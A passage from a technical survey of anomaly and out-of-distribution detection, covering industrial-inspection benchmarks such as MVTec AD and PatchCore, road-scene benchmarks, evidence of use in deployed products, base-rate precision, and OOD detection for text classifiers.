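2. Take features from the network's middle layers, which give a separate vector for each patch of the image.
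3. Store these vectors in a "memory bank" and drop near-duplicates to keep the search fast.
4. For each patch p of a new image, compute the distance from its features f(p) to the closest stored vector m:

s(p) = min_m ‖f(p) − m‖

5. Use the distances as a map of likely defects, and base the score for the whole image on the largest one.

Suppose a photograph of a bottle has 1,000 patches, and a crack crosses three of them. If normal patches have a distance of 1 and cracked ones have a distance of 6, the crack raises the average distance to only 1.015 but the maximum to 6. The network's last layer would be less suitable because it is tuned to tell ImageNet classes apart, and a crack doesn't change the bottle's class.

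PatchCore reached an image-level AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD two years after the dataset appeared. Researchers then tested methods under harder conditions. In the "unified" setting, where one model handles all 15 categories, *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 99.0%, compared with 98.6% for the earlier MambaAD. Other tests limit the number of defect-free training images. With four per category, *CLIP Meets Diffusion* (2025) reports 88.8% for PatchCore and 96.8% for its own method, which reaches 93.2% with none.

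Small differences between AUROC scores near 100% are hard to interpret because some categories have few test images. The toothbrush category has only 12 good test images and 30 defective ones. If a detector ranks one good toothbrush as more anomalous than all 30 defective ones, its AUROC for that category falls by 8.3 points and its average over the 15 categories falls by 0.56 points, more than the gap between 99.0% and 98.6%.

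### Harder successors: VisA, LOCO and MVTec AD 2

VisA, released in 2022, added products with more complex structure, such as circuit boards, and images containing several objects. It was no longer difficult by 2025, when *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues) reported that the best methods on MVTec AD and VisA often differed by less than one percentage point at locating defects.

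LOCO, another dataset from MVTec, has 3,644 images in five categories and adds logical anomalies, such as a missing object or a permitted object in the wrong place. Suppose a bag should contain one long screw and one short screw, but contains two long ones. Every patch may look normal, so PatchCore can find a close match for each in its memory bank. A detector has to relate distant parts of the image to catch the mistake. One track of the 2024 and 2025 VAND challenges, annual anomaly-detection competitions, also used LOCO as its test set. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes how that track tested whether vision-language models could find both structural and logical anomalies after seeing only a few normal images.

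MVTec AD 2 has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent vials, reflective cans and overlapping walnuts. Some of the defects are extremely small, and the test images include lighting conditions absent from training. MVTec keeps the labels of the main test images private and scores submissions on its own server. Entrants to the 2025 VAND challenge could submit only twice a week, which made it harder to tune a detector on the test set.

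When the dataset appeared, no tested method reached an average AU-PRO of 60%. AU-PRO measures how much of each defective region a detector covers, averaged over thresholds that produce few false alarms. *SuperAD* (2025) reports 58.7% for EfficientAD and 53.8% for PatchCore.

The VAND challenge instead uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall over all the pixels at a single threshold. An F1 of 57%, for example, could mean that a detector finds 57% of the defective pixels and 43% of the pixels it flags are not defective. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

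| Method | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| ISVL, winner in 2025 | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4 | 54.4 |

PatchCore has an F1 of 3.7% but an AU-PRO of 53.8%. A badly chosen threshold probably explains much of the difference, because it lowers F1 but does not affect AU-PRO.

In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) kept PatchCore's basic procedure and still reported higher scores than the 2025 winner. They used DINOv3, a much newer pretrained network, and varied the brightness of the training images. They left an eighth of the good training images out of the memory bank and ran the detector on them. They then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting distances, multiplied by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5. SuperAD, the method they built on, had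 chosen a threshold for each product using labelled test images, which a factory might not have.

SuperADD's F1 varied widely between products. Under the training lighting, it was 88% on fabric, 26% on wall plugs and 12% on cans. On cans under mixed lighting, it was 0.4%. Roming and colleagues describe the can defects in the public test images as barely visible to the human eye. They also found that SuperADD often failed to detect missing parts, such as a broken-off piece of a wall plug or the contents of an empty vial. Any method that scores each patch mainly by its own appearance is likely to have this weakness.

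The effects of lighting vary more than the two columns suggest. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of INP-Former, the reconstruction method behind four of the five ranked entries in 2025. Overexposure changed AU-PRO by at most half a point. Underexposure lowered it by 3.1 points for one version and 4.7 for the other, and another altered lighting condition lowered it by 4.3 and 9.3 points, respectively. Each result comes from a single training run, evaluated on the public test images.

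### CAOS: unfamiliar objects on the road

Street scenes vary far more than images of bottles on a production line, so many road-scene detectors start from a semantic segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a known class such as road, pedestrian or vehicle. The detector must flag pixels that belong to any other kind of object. Since the network computes logits for every pixel, researchers can score each one with the MSP or the maximum logit.

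Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the CAOS benchmark and the maximum logit in a 2019 paper. One of the benchmark's two datasets, StreetHazards, comes from a driving simulator. The network trains on 5,125 images from three virtual towns, labelled with 12 classes. The 1,500 test images come from two other towns and contain 250 out-of-place objects, including kangaroos, bathtubs and pirate ships. Because the simulator renders each object as part of the scene, the lighting on the object matches its surroundings.

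The other dataset, BDD-Anomaly, consists of real driving photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues chose motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the anomalies and removed every image containing them from the training set. This left 6,280 training images and 810 test images with anomalies.

| Dataset | Measure | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | AUROC | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| StreetHazards | AUPR | 6.6% | 10.6% |
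| StreetHazards | FPR95 | 33.7% | 26.5% |
| BDD-Anomaly | AUROC | 87.7% | 92.6% |
| BDD-Anomaly | AUPR | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| BDD-Anomaly | FPR95 | 24.5% | 14.0% |

Anomalous pixels are the positive class for FPR95 here. The maximum logit beat the MSP on every measure, but its errors would still be a serious problem for a car. Its FPR95 of 26.5% corresponds to more than 200,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a 720 × 1,280 image.

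Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the comparison with other networks and found that the maximum logit's advantage over the MSP was less consistent. With both networks in their main comparison, the maximum logit had a higher AUPR on both datasets and a lower FPR95 on BDD-Anomaly. On StreetHazards, its FPR95 was higher than the MSP's, at 23.3% against 22.4% with one network and 27.7% against 22.0% with the other.

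### Why scoring each pixel is different

Anomalous pixels make up 0.83% of the average BDD-Anomaly test image, so random guessing would give an AUPR of roughly 1%. The maximum logit's AUPR of 5.4% is several times better but still low. AUROC can still exceed 90% when most of the pixels a detector flags are ordinary, so a high AUROC can obscure this problem.

At the edge of a car, a network may give "car" and "road" similar probabilities, even though both classes are familiar. Suppose their logits are 8 and 0 inside the car, and 8 and 8 at its edge. The MSP falls from almost 1 to 0.5, while the maximum logit stays at 8. Hendrycks and colleagues found that both scores wrongly flagged the outlines of familiar objects, but that the maximum logit did so less. They suggest that one class's logit may rise as the other's falls, which would keep the maximum steady.

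The class of a pixel also depends on its surroundings. Galesso and colleagues note that a network that relies on context may classify a large animal in the middle of the road as a vehicle, because large objects on roads usually are vehicles. Local appearance can mislead too, since a person pictured on a billboard looks like a real pedestrian. Their method, MOoSe, adds several small classifiers that use different amounts of context and averages their outputs. The classifiers' predictions tend to differ on an unfamiliar object, which lowers the confidence. Combined with the maximum logit, MOoSe reduced FPR95 on StreetHazards from 23.3% to 17.6% with one network. However, the predictions also differed on a familiar street sign, which caused a false alarm.

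Finally, the measures above count pixels, but a car has to avoid objects. If a detector finds all 10,000 pixels of a trailer and misses all 100 pixels of a box, it has caught 99% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the two obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark, therefore scores detection of whole objects as well as pixels. It has separate tracks for unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and for obstacles on the road.

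Fishyscapes, a benchmark from 2019, includes street scenes with objects pasted into them. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise this approach because a pasted object may have the wrong lighting or orientation, so a detector could learn to spot the editing. The objection is sound, though they were promoting a rival benchmark. Resizing artefacts in LSUN caused a similar problem. The criticism doesn't apply to the part of Fishyscapes based on Lost and Found, a set of real photographs of road obstacles. However, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, only nine of the objects in Lost and Found appear solely in its test set. The obstacles also fill only 0.11% of the average image.

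### ADBench and tabular data

Anomaly detection has also long been used on tabular data, such as records of card payments or patients. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. None of the unsupervised algorithms, which learn without labels, was statistically better than the others across all the datasets. OpenOOD similarly found "no single winner" among image detectors.

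With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods that could use the labels beat the best unsupervised method. The one-class protocol rules out such labels, so its results may understate how well a factory could detect defects after collecting its first few examples.

### Two meanings of "abnormal"

In factory inspection, a product is abnormal if it differs even slightly from the good examples. Most OOD image work would treat a cracked bottle as a covariate-shifted ID image and accept it, but an inspector wants to reject it. MVTec AD 2, like OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, also includes changes that a detector should ignore, such as dim lighting, which doesn't make a good vial defective.

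The CAOS benchmark follows the OOD convention. In BDD-Anomaly, bicycles are anomalous only because Hendrycks and colleagues left them out of the training classes, although they are common on real streets. A badly dented car would count as normal because "vehicle" is a known class.

Researchers on the two sides worked largely apart. In a 2021 survey, Salehi and colleagues wrote that the fields "have not cross-pollinated". They noted that outlier exposure closely resembles a method from semi-supervised anomaly detection, though each was considered new in its own field. There was some contact, however. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, and when Bergmann and colleagues left variational autoencoders out of their tests in 2019, they cited his and Nalisnick's work on the failures of deep generative models.

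Methods don't always transfer between factory inspection and road scenes. Reconstruction has worked well for detecting product defects, but an autoencoder had an AUROC of only 66% on StreetHazards and 64% on BDD-Anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of layout and lighting in street scenes. A network trained to reconstruct such varied scenes may also reconstruct anomalous objects well.

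Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024) combine the two traditions more closely in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, which covers steel rolling. They start from a classifier of known defects and try to detect new types, so a familiar kind of crack is in-distribution even though the steel is faulty. They build on MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, and also use engineers' grouping of the defects into families. They reject outlier exposure because they assume that no examples of new faults are available in advance.

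### Distance from real use

MVTec AD is closer to a real task than a test that separates CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, but its defects are handmade and its lighting is tightly controlled. *ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printed products with some defects collected from the factory floor, cites evidence that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so exaggerate how well methods would work in industry.

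Defects are also far more common in the test images than in most factories. In MVTec AD, 73% of the test images show a defect. In a batch of 1,000 products with one defective item, a detector that catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of good products would flag about 50 good products and at most one defective one.

MVTec AD 2 removes some of these advantages by varying the lighting, hiding labels and using a measure that requires a threshold. Speed is still a problem. Heckler-Kram and colleagues say that much of the improvement in the 2025 entries came from large pretrained networks, and that researchers need to make such methods efficient enough for use on site. SuperADD's network has about 840 million parameters. The VAND (2026) challenge offered a separate prize for the best balance of speed and accuracy, and added a track on retail logistics, where products vary widely in pose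 and appearance.

Realism and variety are hard to combine in a road benchmark. StreetHazards has 250 unusual objects, but its streets are simulated and some of the objects, such as a pirate ship, are unlikely to appear on a road. BDD-Anomaly has real streets but only three anomalous classes, all of which a driving system's designers would normally include in training. RoadAnomaly, which Galesso and colleagues also use, has real photographs of many kinds of unusual object, but it contains only 60 images.

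## Use in deployed systems

Benchmark scores do not show whether anyone relies on these detectors. This section sorts the evidence of use into four grades. "Documented use" means that a product's maker names a method from the research literature or traces the product to that research. "Other means" covers products that do the same task with a different method or an undisclosed one. A "trial" tests a method on operational data, such as photographs taken in a warehouse, whether or not anyone then adopts it. A "requirement" is a standard or guideline that calls for this kind of detection.

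Software makers describe the detection features customers can turn on, but they rarely report how many customers use them or how often the alarms are correct.

### Factory inspection software

MVTec, the company behind the MVTec AD and LOCO datasets, sells HALCON, a machine-vision library for programmers, and MERLIC, which needs no programming. *Anomaly Detection and Global Context Anomaly Detection*, a chapter of the HALCON manual, describes two detectors that train only on images without anomalies. Both give every pixel a score, and by default the image's score is its highest pixel score, as in PatchCore. The simpler detector finds structural flaws, such as a worm in an apple. Global Context Anomaly Detection adds a second network that processes the whole image, so it can also detect an undamaged apple among lemons.

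According to MVTec, its research department of about a dozen scientists developed Global Context Anomaly Detection, which reached MERLIC six months after it reached HALCON. This counts as documented use because the company traces the feature to the department that also produced MVTec AD. But the manual chapter doesn't cite a paper, so a customer can't easily match the product to a published score.

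PatchCore's use is more clearly documented. MathWorks' *Localize Industrial Defects Using PatchCore Anomaly Detector* shows MATLAB users how to find defects on circuit boards with the method. In *Visual anomaly detection for manufacturing*, the AI company Clarifai announced a PatchCore-based product that was not yet on general release. Clarifai's case is weaker evidence because a pre-release announcement reveals little about customers.

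Anomalib, an open-source library that began at Intel, collects many such methods. Voxel51's tutorial *Anomaly Detection with FiftyOne and Anomalib* lists PatchCore, PaDiM, FastFlow and Reverse Distillation among them. Engineers can install published methods from the library, but an installation is weak evidence of deployment because it may be for a student's project rather than a production line.

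Amazon Lookout for Vision was a cloud service that found defects in customers' product images. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced its closure on October 10, 2024, according to AWS's *Train custom computer vision defect detection model using Amazon SageMaker*. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Lookout for Vision* gives October 31, 2025 as the date when customers would lose access. Part of the work on PatchCore took place during a research internship at AWS, but that doesn't establish that the service used PatchCore.

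AWS directed customers of the closed service to a pretrained defect-detection model that they can fine-tune on their own images. AWS says training ignores unlabeled images, which suggests ordinary supervised learning rather than the one-class protocol. The closure removed a prominent product from the market, but it is limited evidence against the technology, because a company can close a working service for commercial reasons.

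### A trial on retail goods

Amazon has also published a much harder test, which counts as a trial on operational data. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) contains 238,421 photographs of 48,376 different retail items, taken from above with each item in a tray. The defects include crushed boxes, torn books and spilled detergent. Amazon Science's *Novel “Kaputt” dataset sets new benchmark for large-scale visual defect detection* (2025) presents the release as a step in the company's efforts to automate defect detection.

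A factory can photograph one product hundreds of times in the same position. But in the Amazon test, a detector gets at most three reference photographs of an item, and the item may lie in any position or have different packaging. A few of the reference photographs show defective items. Höfer and colleagues compared detectors given no labelled defects for training with detectors given thousands.

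| Method | Labelled defects in training | AUROC | Defects caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| PatchCore | None | 54.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five examples in the prompt | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| PatchCore with fine-tuned features | Full training set | 60.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Full training set | 88.4% | 30.0% |
| Small vision transformer | Full training set | 94.3% | 59.4% |

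PatchCore, which had scored up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, was barely better than chance. It tended to flag harmless differences, such as a new viewpoint or new packaging. For example, the back of an intact book can differ more from a photograph of its front cover than a torn front cover does. PatchCore may still work on a production line with a fixed camera, but a score from one setting is weak evidence of performance in another.

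The supervised networks were trained with more defective items than most operators have at first. When Höfer and colleagues reduced the share of defective items in the training set to 1%, a vision transformer had an AUROC of 74.4%. Reference photographs did not help the supervised models. With one automated training system, adding them lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 84.3%, perhaps because the system averaged the features of the test image with those of its references.

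The steel-rolling study by Sergin and colleagues is another trial, with a co-author from the inspection firm OG Technology. The images show 14 types of defect, which engineers had grouped into eight subcategories. The researchers trained the classifier to treat confusing related defects as a smaller error than confusing unrelated ones. They also scored whether its predictions fitted the engineers' grouping, and they report better detection of new defect types. The experiments used recorded images, so the study doesn't show that a mill adopted the method.

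### The base-rate problem

The defect rate in the Amazon dataset is 28.6%, because Höfer and colleagues balanced it to resemble existing benchmarks. Deployed systems usually see far fewer unfamiliar inputs, so an operator can trust an alarm less.

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is OOD. Its detector catches 95% of the outliers and wrongly flags 20% of the familiar inputs. There are 100 outliers, so it raises 95 true alarms and misses five. There are 99,900 familiar inputs, so it also raises 19,980 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 95/20,075, or about 0.5%. In general,

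precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of outliers among all inputs, TPR is the share of outliers caught and FPR is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. If 28.6% of the inputs were outliers, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 66%.

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of outliers. *Fully Convolutional Cross-Scale-Flows for Image-based Defect Detection* (2021) treats this as a strength and calls the measure "representative for realistic settings". But an operator has to deal with the alarms, and the number of false alarms per true one depends heavily on how rare outliers are.

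At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best network in the Amazon trial catches 59.4% of defects. About 32% of the test items are defective, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be correct. If only 1 in 1,000 items were defective, the same rates would give 59 true alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 items, a precision of 5.6%. PatchCore would find two of the 100 defects with the same number of false alarms.

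For half of the alarms in the original example to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.095% while the detector still caught 95% of outliers. Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring such a low rate. With 10,000 familiar test images, a rate of 0.095% is only nine or ten false alarms, so about ten more unusual photographs could double the estimate.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a person who checks only flagged inputs finds one outlier for every 211 checks, compared with one in 1,000 without the detector. If each check takes 30 seconds, reviewing all the alarms takes about 167 hours. That may be worthwhile if a missed outlier could injure someone, but not if it would only spoil a packet of biscuits.

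### Classifiers that can reject an input

Factory software has to handle unfamiliar objects as well as flawed versions of familiar ones. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, notes that MVTec AD and VisA only separate good products from defective ones. A machine that sorts goods into several classes must also recognise objects that belong to none of them.

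MVTec released HALCON 24.11, which includes out-of-distribution detection, on November 20, 2024. The release notes include the example of a metal object that reaches a classifier trained only on glass bottles. In an example from the manual's *Classification* chapter, a classifier of apples, lemons and oranges assigns an unfamiliar object a 65% confidence of being an apple, while the added detector marks it as out-of-distribution.

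The company doesn't disclose how the detector computes its score. According to the documentation for *fit_dl_out_of_distribution*, the function that adds the detector, it works on an already trained classifier and needs the original training data, with enough varied examples of every class. A detector based on feature distances would need the same things, but other kinds might too. OpenOOD tests the same task, but because the company doesn't name its method, the product isn't counted here as using a benchmarked one.

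HALCON has an older method for a simpler type of neural network. According to MVTec, users can add a rejection class to the network, and the software generates artificial samples outside the known classes to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues found this "none of the above" approach weaker than outlier exposure in their own experiments.

The closest link to the 2016 baseline is in MathWorks' software, which includes the MSP under the name "baseline", as well as ODIN and energy. MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* documents how MATLAB users can score a network's inputs and reject predictions on those that count as OOD. MathWorks' definition of OOD data includes images of familiar classes taken under new conditions. A user who follows this definition would want the detector to flag these images, but OpenOOD's full-spectrum test counts flagging them as an error.

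Dialogue platforms have long rejected inputs that their classifiers assign low confidence. A banking chatbot assigns each message to an intent such as "check balance" or "report a lost card", and a question about the weather fits none of these. In Rasa, an open-source chatbot framework, the FallbackClassifier component assigns a message to a special fallback intent if the top confidence is below a threshold, and it can also do so if the top two confidences are too close. Google's Dialogflow likewise chooses a fallback intent when confidence is below its classification threshold, and developers can give that intent examples of phrases the chatbot should not try to handle.

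When Rasa's confidences come from a softmax, its first rule is the same as thresholding the MSP. This makes dialogue systems the most familiar use of something like the baseline. It is poor evidence of the paper's influence, because engineers rejected low-confidence predictions long before 2016. Both platforms fit best in the "other means" category. Their thresholds also catch familiar requests that are worded unclearly, which is reasonable because the chatbot should ask the user to rephrase those too.

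### Setting a threshold without outliers

A product needs a single threshold, often before its designer has seen any outliers. HALCON's out-of-distribution function computes a threshold from the classifier's training data. The user can change the threshold by hand and can add outliers to evaluate the result, but the fitting doesn't use them. For HALCON's anomaly detectors, the user has to supply the thresholds, although the software can suggest some. Clarifai asks its customers for about ten anomalous examples per category for calibration and testing.

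A common method is to choose the threshold that would accept 95% of the training data. This fixes the expected share of false alarms on similar data but leaves the share of missed outliers unknown. DataEval, a set of tools for testing data and models that the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has supported, demonstrates this in its tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples*. The tutorial trains detectors on handwritten digits from 0 to 7, then tests them on 1,000 new examples of those digits and 1,000 examples of 8 and 9.

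| Detector | Familiar digits wrongly flagged | Unseen digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, by angle between features | 4.8% | 37.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, by straight-line distance | 4.2% | 21.8% |
| Autoencoder | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| Autoencoder with a density model | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.1% | 4.8% |

All five methods have false-alarm rates fairly close to the intended 5%, but they catch very different shares of the unseen digits. The variational autoencoder, which represents each image as a range of possible codes instead of a single one, flags familiar digits more often than unfamiliar ones. A designer who tested only on familiar digits would have missed this failure.

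These are small networks trained for only three passes through the data, and the digit 8 has loops like those in 0 and 6. DataEval says better features would probably improve the results and advises users to expect detection rates of 20% to 80%. Some outliers are therefore still useful for testing, even if they aren't used to set the threshold. Testing on them can't guarantee that a detector will catch other outliers, but it can reveal that the detector misses an obvious one.

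### Monitoring batches

Some products that seem to detect unfamiliar inputs are drift monitors, which test whether a batch of recent inputs has the same distribution as the training data. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* treats drift detection and OOD detection as separate functions and advises using both. Its examples of a shift that affects a whole batch include a vehicle detector trained in clear daylight and then used in fog.

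One of DataEval's drift tests trains an autoencoder on reference data and compares average reconstruction errors:

z = (mean error of the batch − mean error of the reference data) / (σ / √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reference errors, and n is the batch size, capped at 75 so that large batches don't trigger alarms over trivial differences. If a batch of 1,000 images contains one outlier whose error is five standard deviations above the mean, the outlier raises the batch average by 0.005 standard deviations, which gives a z of 0.04. An alarm at the usual 5% significance level needs a z of about 1.64, or about 38 such outliers. A detector that scores each image separately could easily flag the one outlier.

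If fog raised every image's error by half a standard deviation, z would be 4.3 and the drift test would raise an alarm. But a detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile would flag only about 13% of the foggy images, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Google's Vertex AI Model Monitoring compare inputs collected over a period with a baseline. They are useful for deciding when to retrain a model, but they can't stop a prediction on one strange input before somebody acts on it, so they shouldn't count as deployed OOD detection as the benchmarks define it.

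DataEval offers detectors for individual inputs, including nearest neighbours and autoencoders, so it is a documented use of methods from the literature. One detector trains a classifier to tell the reference data from the new inputs and scores each new input by how reliably the classifier separates it. An image's score therefore depends on the other images submitted with it, and every call requires several rounds of training. This makes the detector better suited to reviewing a collected dataset than to checking camera images that need an immediate answer. DataEval's documentation shows what evaluators can test, but it doesn't establish that any fielded weapon or vehicle carries such a detector.

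### Medical imaging

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) tested OOD detection on clinical records. Their classifier identified common skin conditions and also had to recognise when a patient had a rare condition absent from its classes. They used some rare conditions as training outliers and kept others for the test. They gave the network several outlier classes instead of one "other" class, and summed the probabilities of those classes to get the detection score.

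The design suits medicine because a hospital may have a few cases each of many rare diseases, too few to train a classifier to identify each disease, but enough in total to train it to recognize unfamiliar disease. The trial used past cases, so it doesn't show what doctors or patients would do after an alarm.

IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, has a simpler input check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in 2018 for use without a specialist to interpret the images. The software first checks whether the photographs are good enough, and if they are not, the operator can take new ones. This covers only part of the problem, because a sharp photograph can show a disease that the software was not designed to find.

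Written instructions can exclude some unusual cases before a camera or detector is used. The FDA advised against using IDx-DR on patients with certain symptoms or a history of some eye treatments, such as laser surgery. Staff can identify these patients by asking them. Such instructions work only for exceptions that the designers foresaw.

### Driving and aviation

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a component failure, such as when a camera works perfectly but the software misinterprets an overturned lorry. The standard separates known scenarios from unknown ones and requires manufacturers to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. OOD detection could contribute to that, but so could more road testing, a second type of sensor or a lower speed limit, so the standard requires OOD detection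 only indirectly. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles more specifically.

In the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the conditions for which its performance holds, and to inform users of deviations. This is close to a requirement for an out-of-distribution detector, although the concept paper is not binding law.

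Checking operating conditions can be much easier than recognising new content. Simple rules can check whether altitude, time of day or camera temperature is within permitted limits, but an image of an unfamiliar obstacle on a runway may be taken within all those limits. To detect the obstacle, an applicant would need something closer to the methods in the benchmarks, with evidence that it works at the low false-alarm rates acceptable in a cockpit.

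### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone or something can respond in time. MVTec suggests stopping the machine in its release notes, but sending the image for further review in its manual. With the 20,075 alarms in the base-rate example, an inspector could look at each flagged image, but a factory that stopped its line for every alarm would halt about once every five items.

Other systems can ask for a better input. A chatbot can ask the user to rephrase a question, and a clinic can photograph an eye again. This helps if the problem was poor wording or a blurred image, but not if the chatbot doesn't cover the topic or the eye has a disease missing from the training data, so a person must also be available to take over. A car on a motorway has fewer options, because braking hard and waiting for a person can each be unsafe.

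MVTec also recommends using high OOD scores to choose new training images, because the network is likely to learn more from images unlike the existing ones. In HALCON, the user has to remove the detector from the model before adding a class or continuing training, and fit it again afterwards. The old threshold no longer applies once the classifier has changed, and MVTec advises a new evaluation after any manual change to the threshold.

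### Undisclosed methods

Among the products with a documented method, PatchCore and other anomaly detectors for inspection appear more often than the scores benchmarked on OpenOOD. MathWorks offers three of those scores, and DataEval offers a nearest-neighbour method. ReAct, ASH, ViM and outlier exposure do not appear in any of the product documents discussed above.

A lack of public documents is weak evidence of a lack of use when an organisation has reasons for secrecy. MVTec has a commercial reason not to reveal how HALCON computes its OOD score, and it could be using almost any published detector. Carmakers may keep their perception systems secret from competitors, and armed forces have stronger reasons to hide how a system recognises unfamiliar targets.

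Rasa is open source, so anyone can read its code and confirm that its fallback rule depends on the classifier's confidences. The Amazon trial is more informative still, because the company had a large practical need and the staff to meet it, and it reported that a leading method failed on Amazon's own goods and that networks trained on labelled defects did better.

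## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models

Chatbot developers had long sent low-confidence messages to a fallback reply, but they had few public datasets for measuring how well this worked. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) supplied one, which later papers call CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests in 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a joke. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are "out-of-scope", meaning they match none of the intents.

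### Text classifiers

Crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and out-of-scope requests, so the two groups are similar in style. Hendrycks and Gimpel had taken outliers from other datasets or held-out topics, which Larson and colleagues consider too different from the training data. The more realistic outliers were harder to collect, because when workers were asked for out-of-scope requests, about 31% of the requests they wrote were in scope.

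After fine-tuning, BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, labelled 96% of in-scope requests correctly. With a threshold on its maximum softmax probability (MSP), it caught only 52% of out-of-scope requests. If wrongly rejected requests count as errors in the 96% figure, the threshold rejected at most 4% of in-scope requests, so a stricter one would probably have caught more out-of-scope requests. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data with 3,000 in-scope requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones, which may have favoured a lenient threshold.

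They also added a 151st class for out-of-scope requests. BERT then caught 40% of these requests when trained on 100 out-of-scope examples and 59% when trained on 250. The best result in the study was 66%, from Rasa's classifier with 250 examples.

Pretraining nevertheless made a large difference to detection. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on SST-2 film reviews and used the MSP to detect text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The table gives averages over the five datasets. FPR95 is the share of film reviews wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

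| Classifier | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (word counts, ignoring order) | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT Base | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 88.7% | 43.0% |

Three of the classifiers are transformers, the network design behind most modern language models. The older classifiers were often more confident about outliers than about film reviews. When the outliers were newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 17%, while RoBERTa, a transformer, reached 90%.

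The amount of pretraining text can't fully explain the gap. BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while GloVe, a set of word vectors used by some of the older classifiers, was trained on about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse data and the training objective both help, but they leave the cause open.

### Background shift and semantic shift

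In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) argue that a film-review classifier will rarely receive a newsgroup post about motorcycles, since users usually know what a system is for. They propose a finer division of out-of-distribution texts, based on whether semantic or background features change. Semantic features, such as "best" in a positive review, help to predict a text's label. Background features, such as genre or subject, don't depend on the label. A film-review classifier that receives book reviews encounters background shift, a form of covariate shift, because "movie" becomes "book" but words of praise stay much the same. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is an example of semantic shift.

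They compared the MSP of a RoBERTa classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token from those before it. Both had been fine-tuned on the ID data. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. Familiar text should have low perplexity.

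The two scores should respond to different shifts. Write x_s for the semantic features and x_b for the background features, and assume that they are independent. Then

p(y | x) ∝ p(x_b) · p(x_s | y) · p(y)

The probability of the background, p(x_b), is the same for every label y, so it cancels when the classifier's probabilities are normalized. An ideal classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) therefore doesn't change with the background. Perplexity depends on the whole text, including the background.

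| ID data | Outliers | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | Other news categories | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Other Wikipedia categories | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | Background | 94.6% | 78.7% |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs, and the MSP did better on both semantic-shift pairs. Two pairs are weak evidence that the MSP is better at detecting semantic shift, though the derivation and a simulation also support this.

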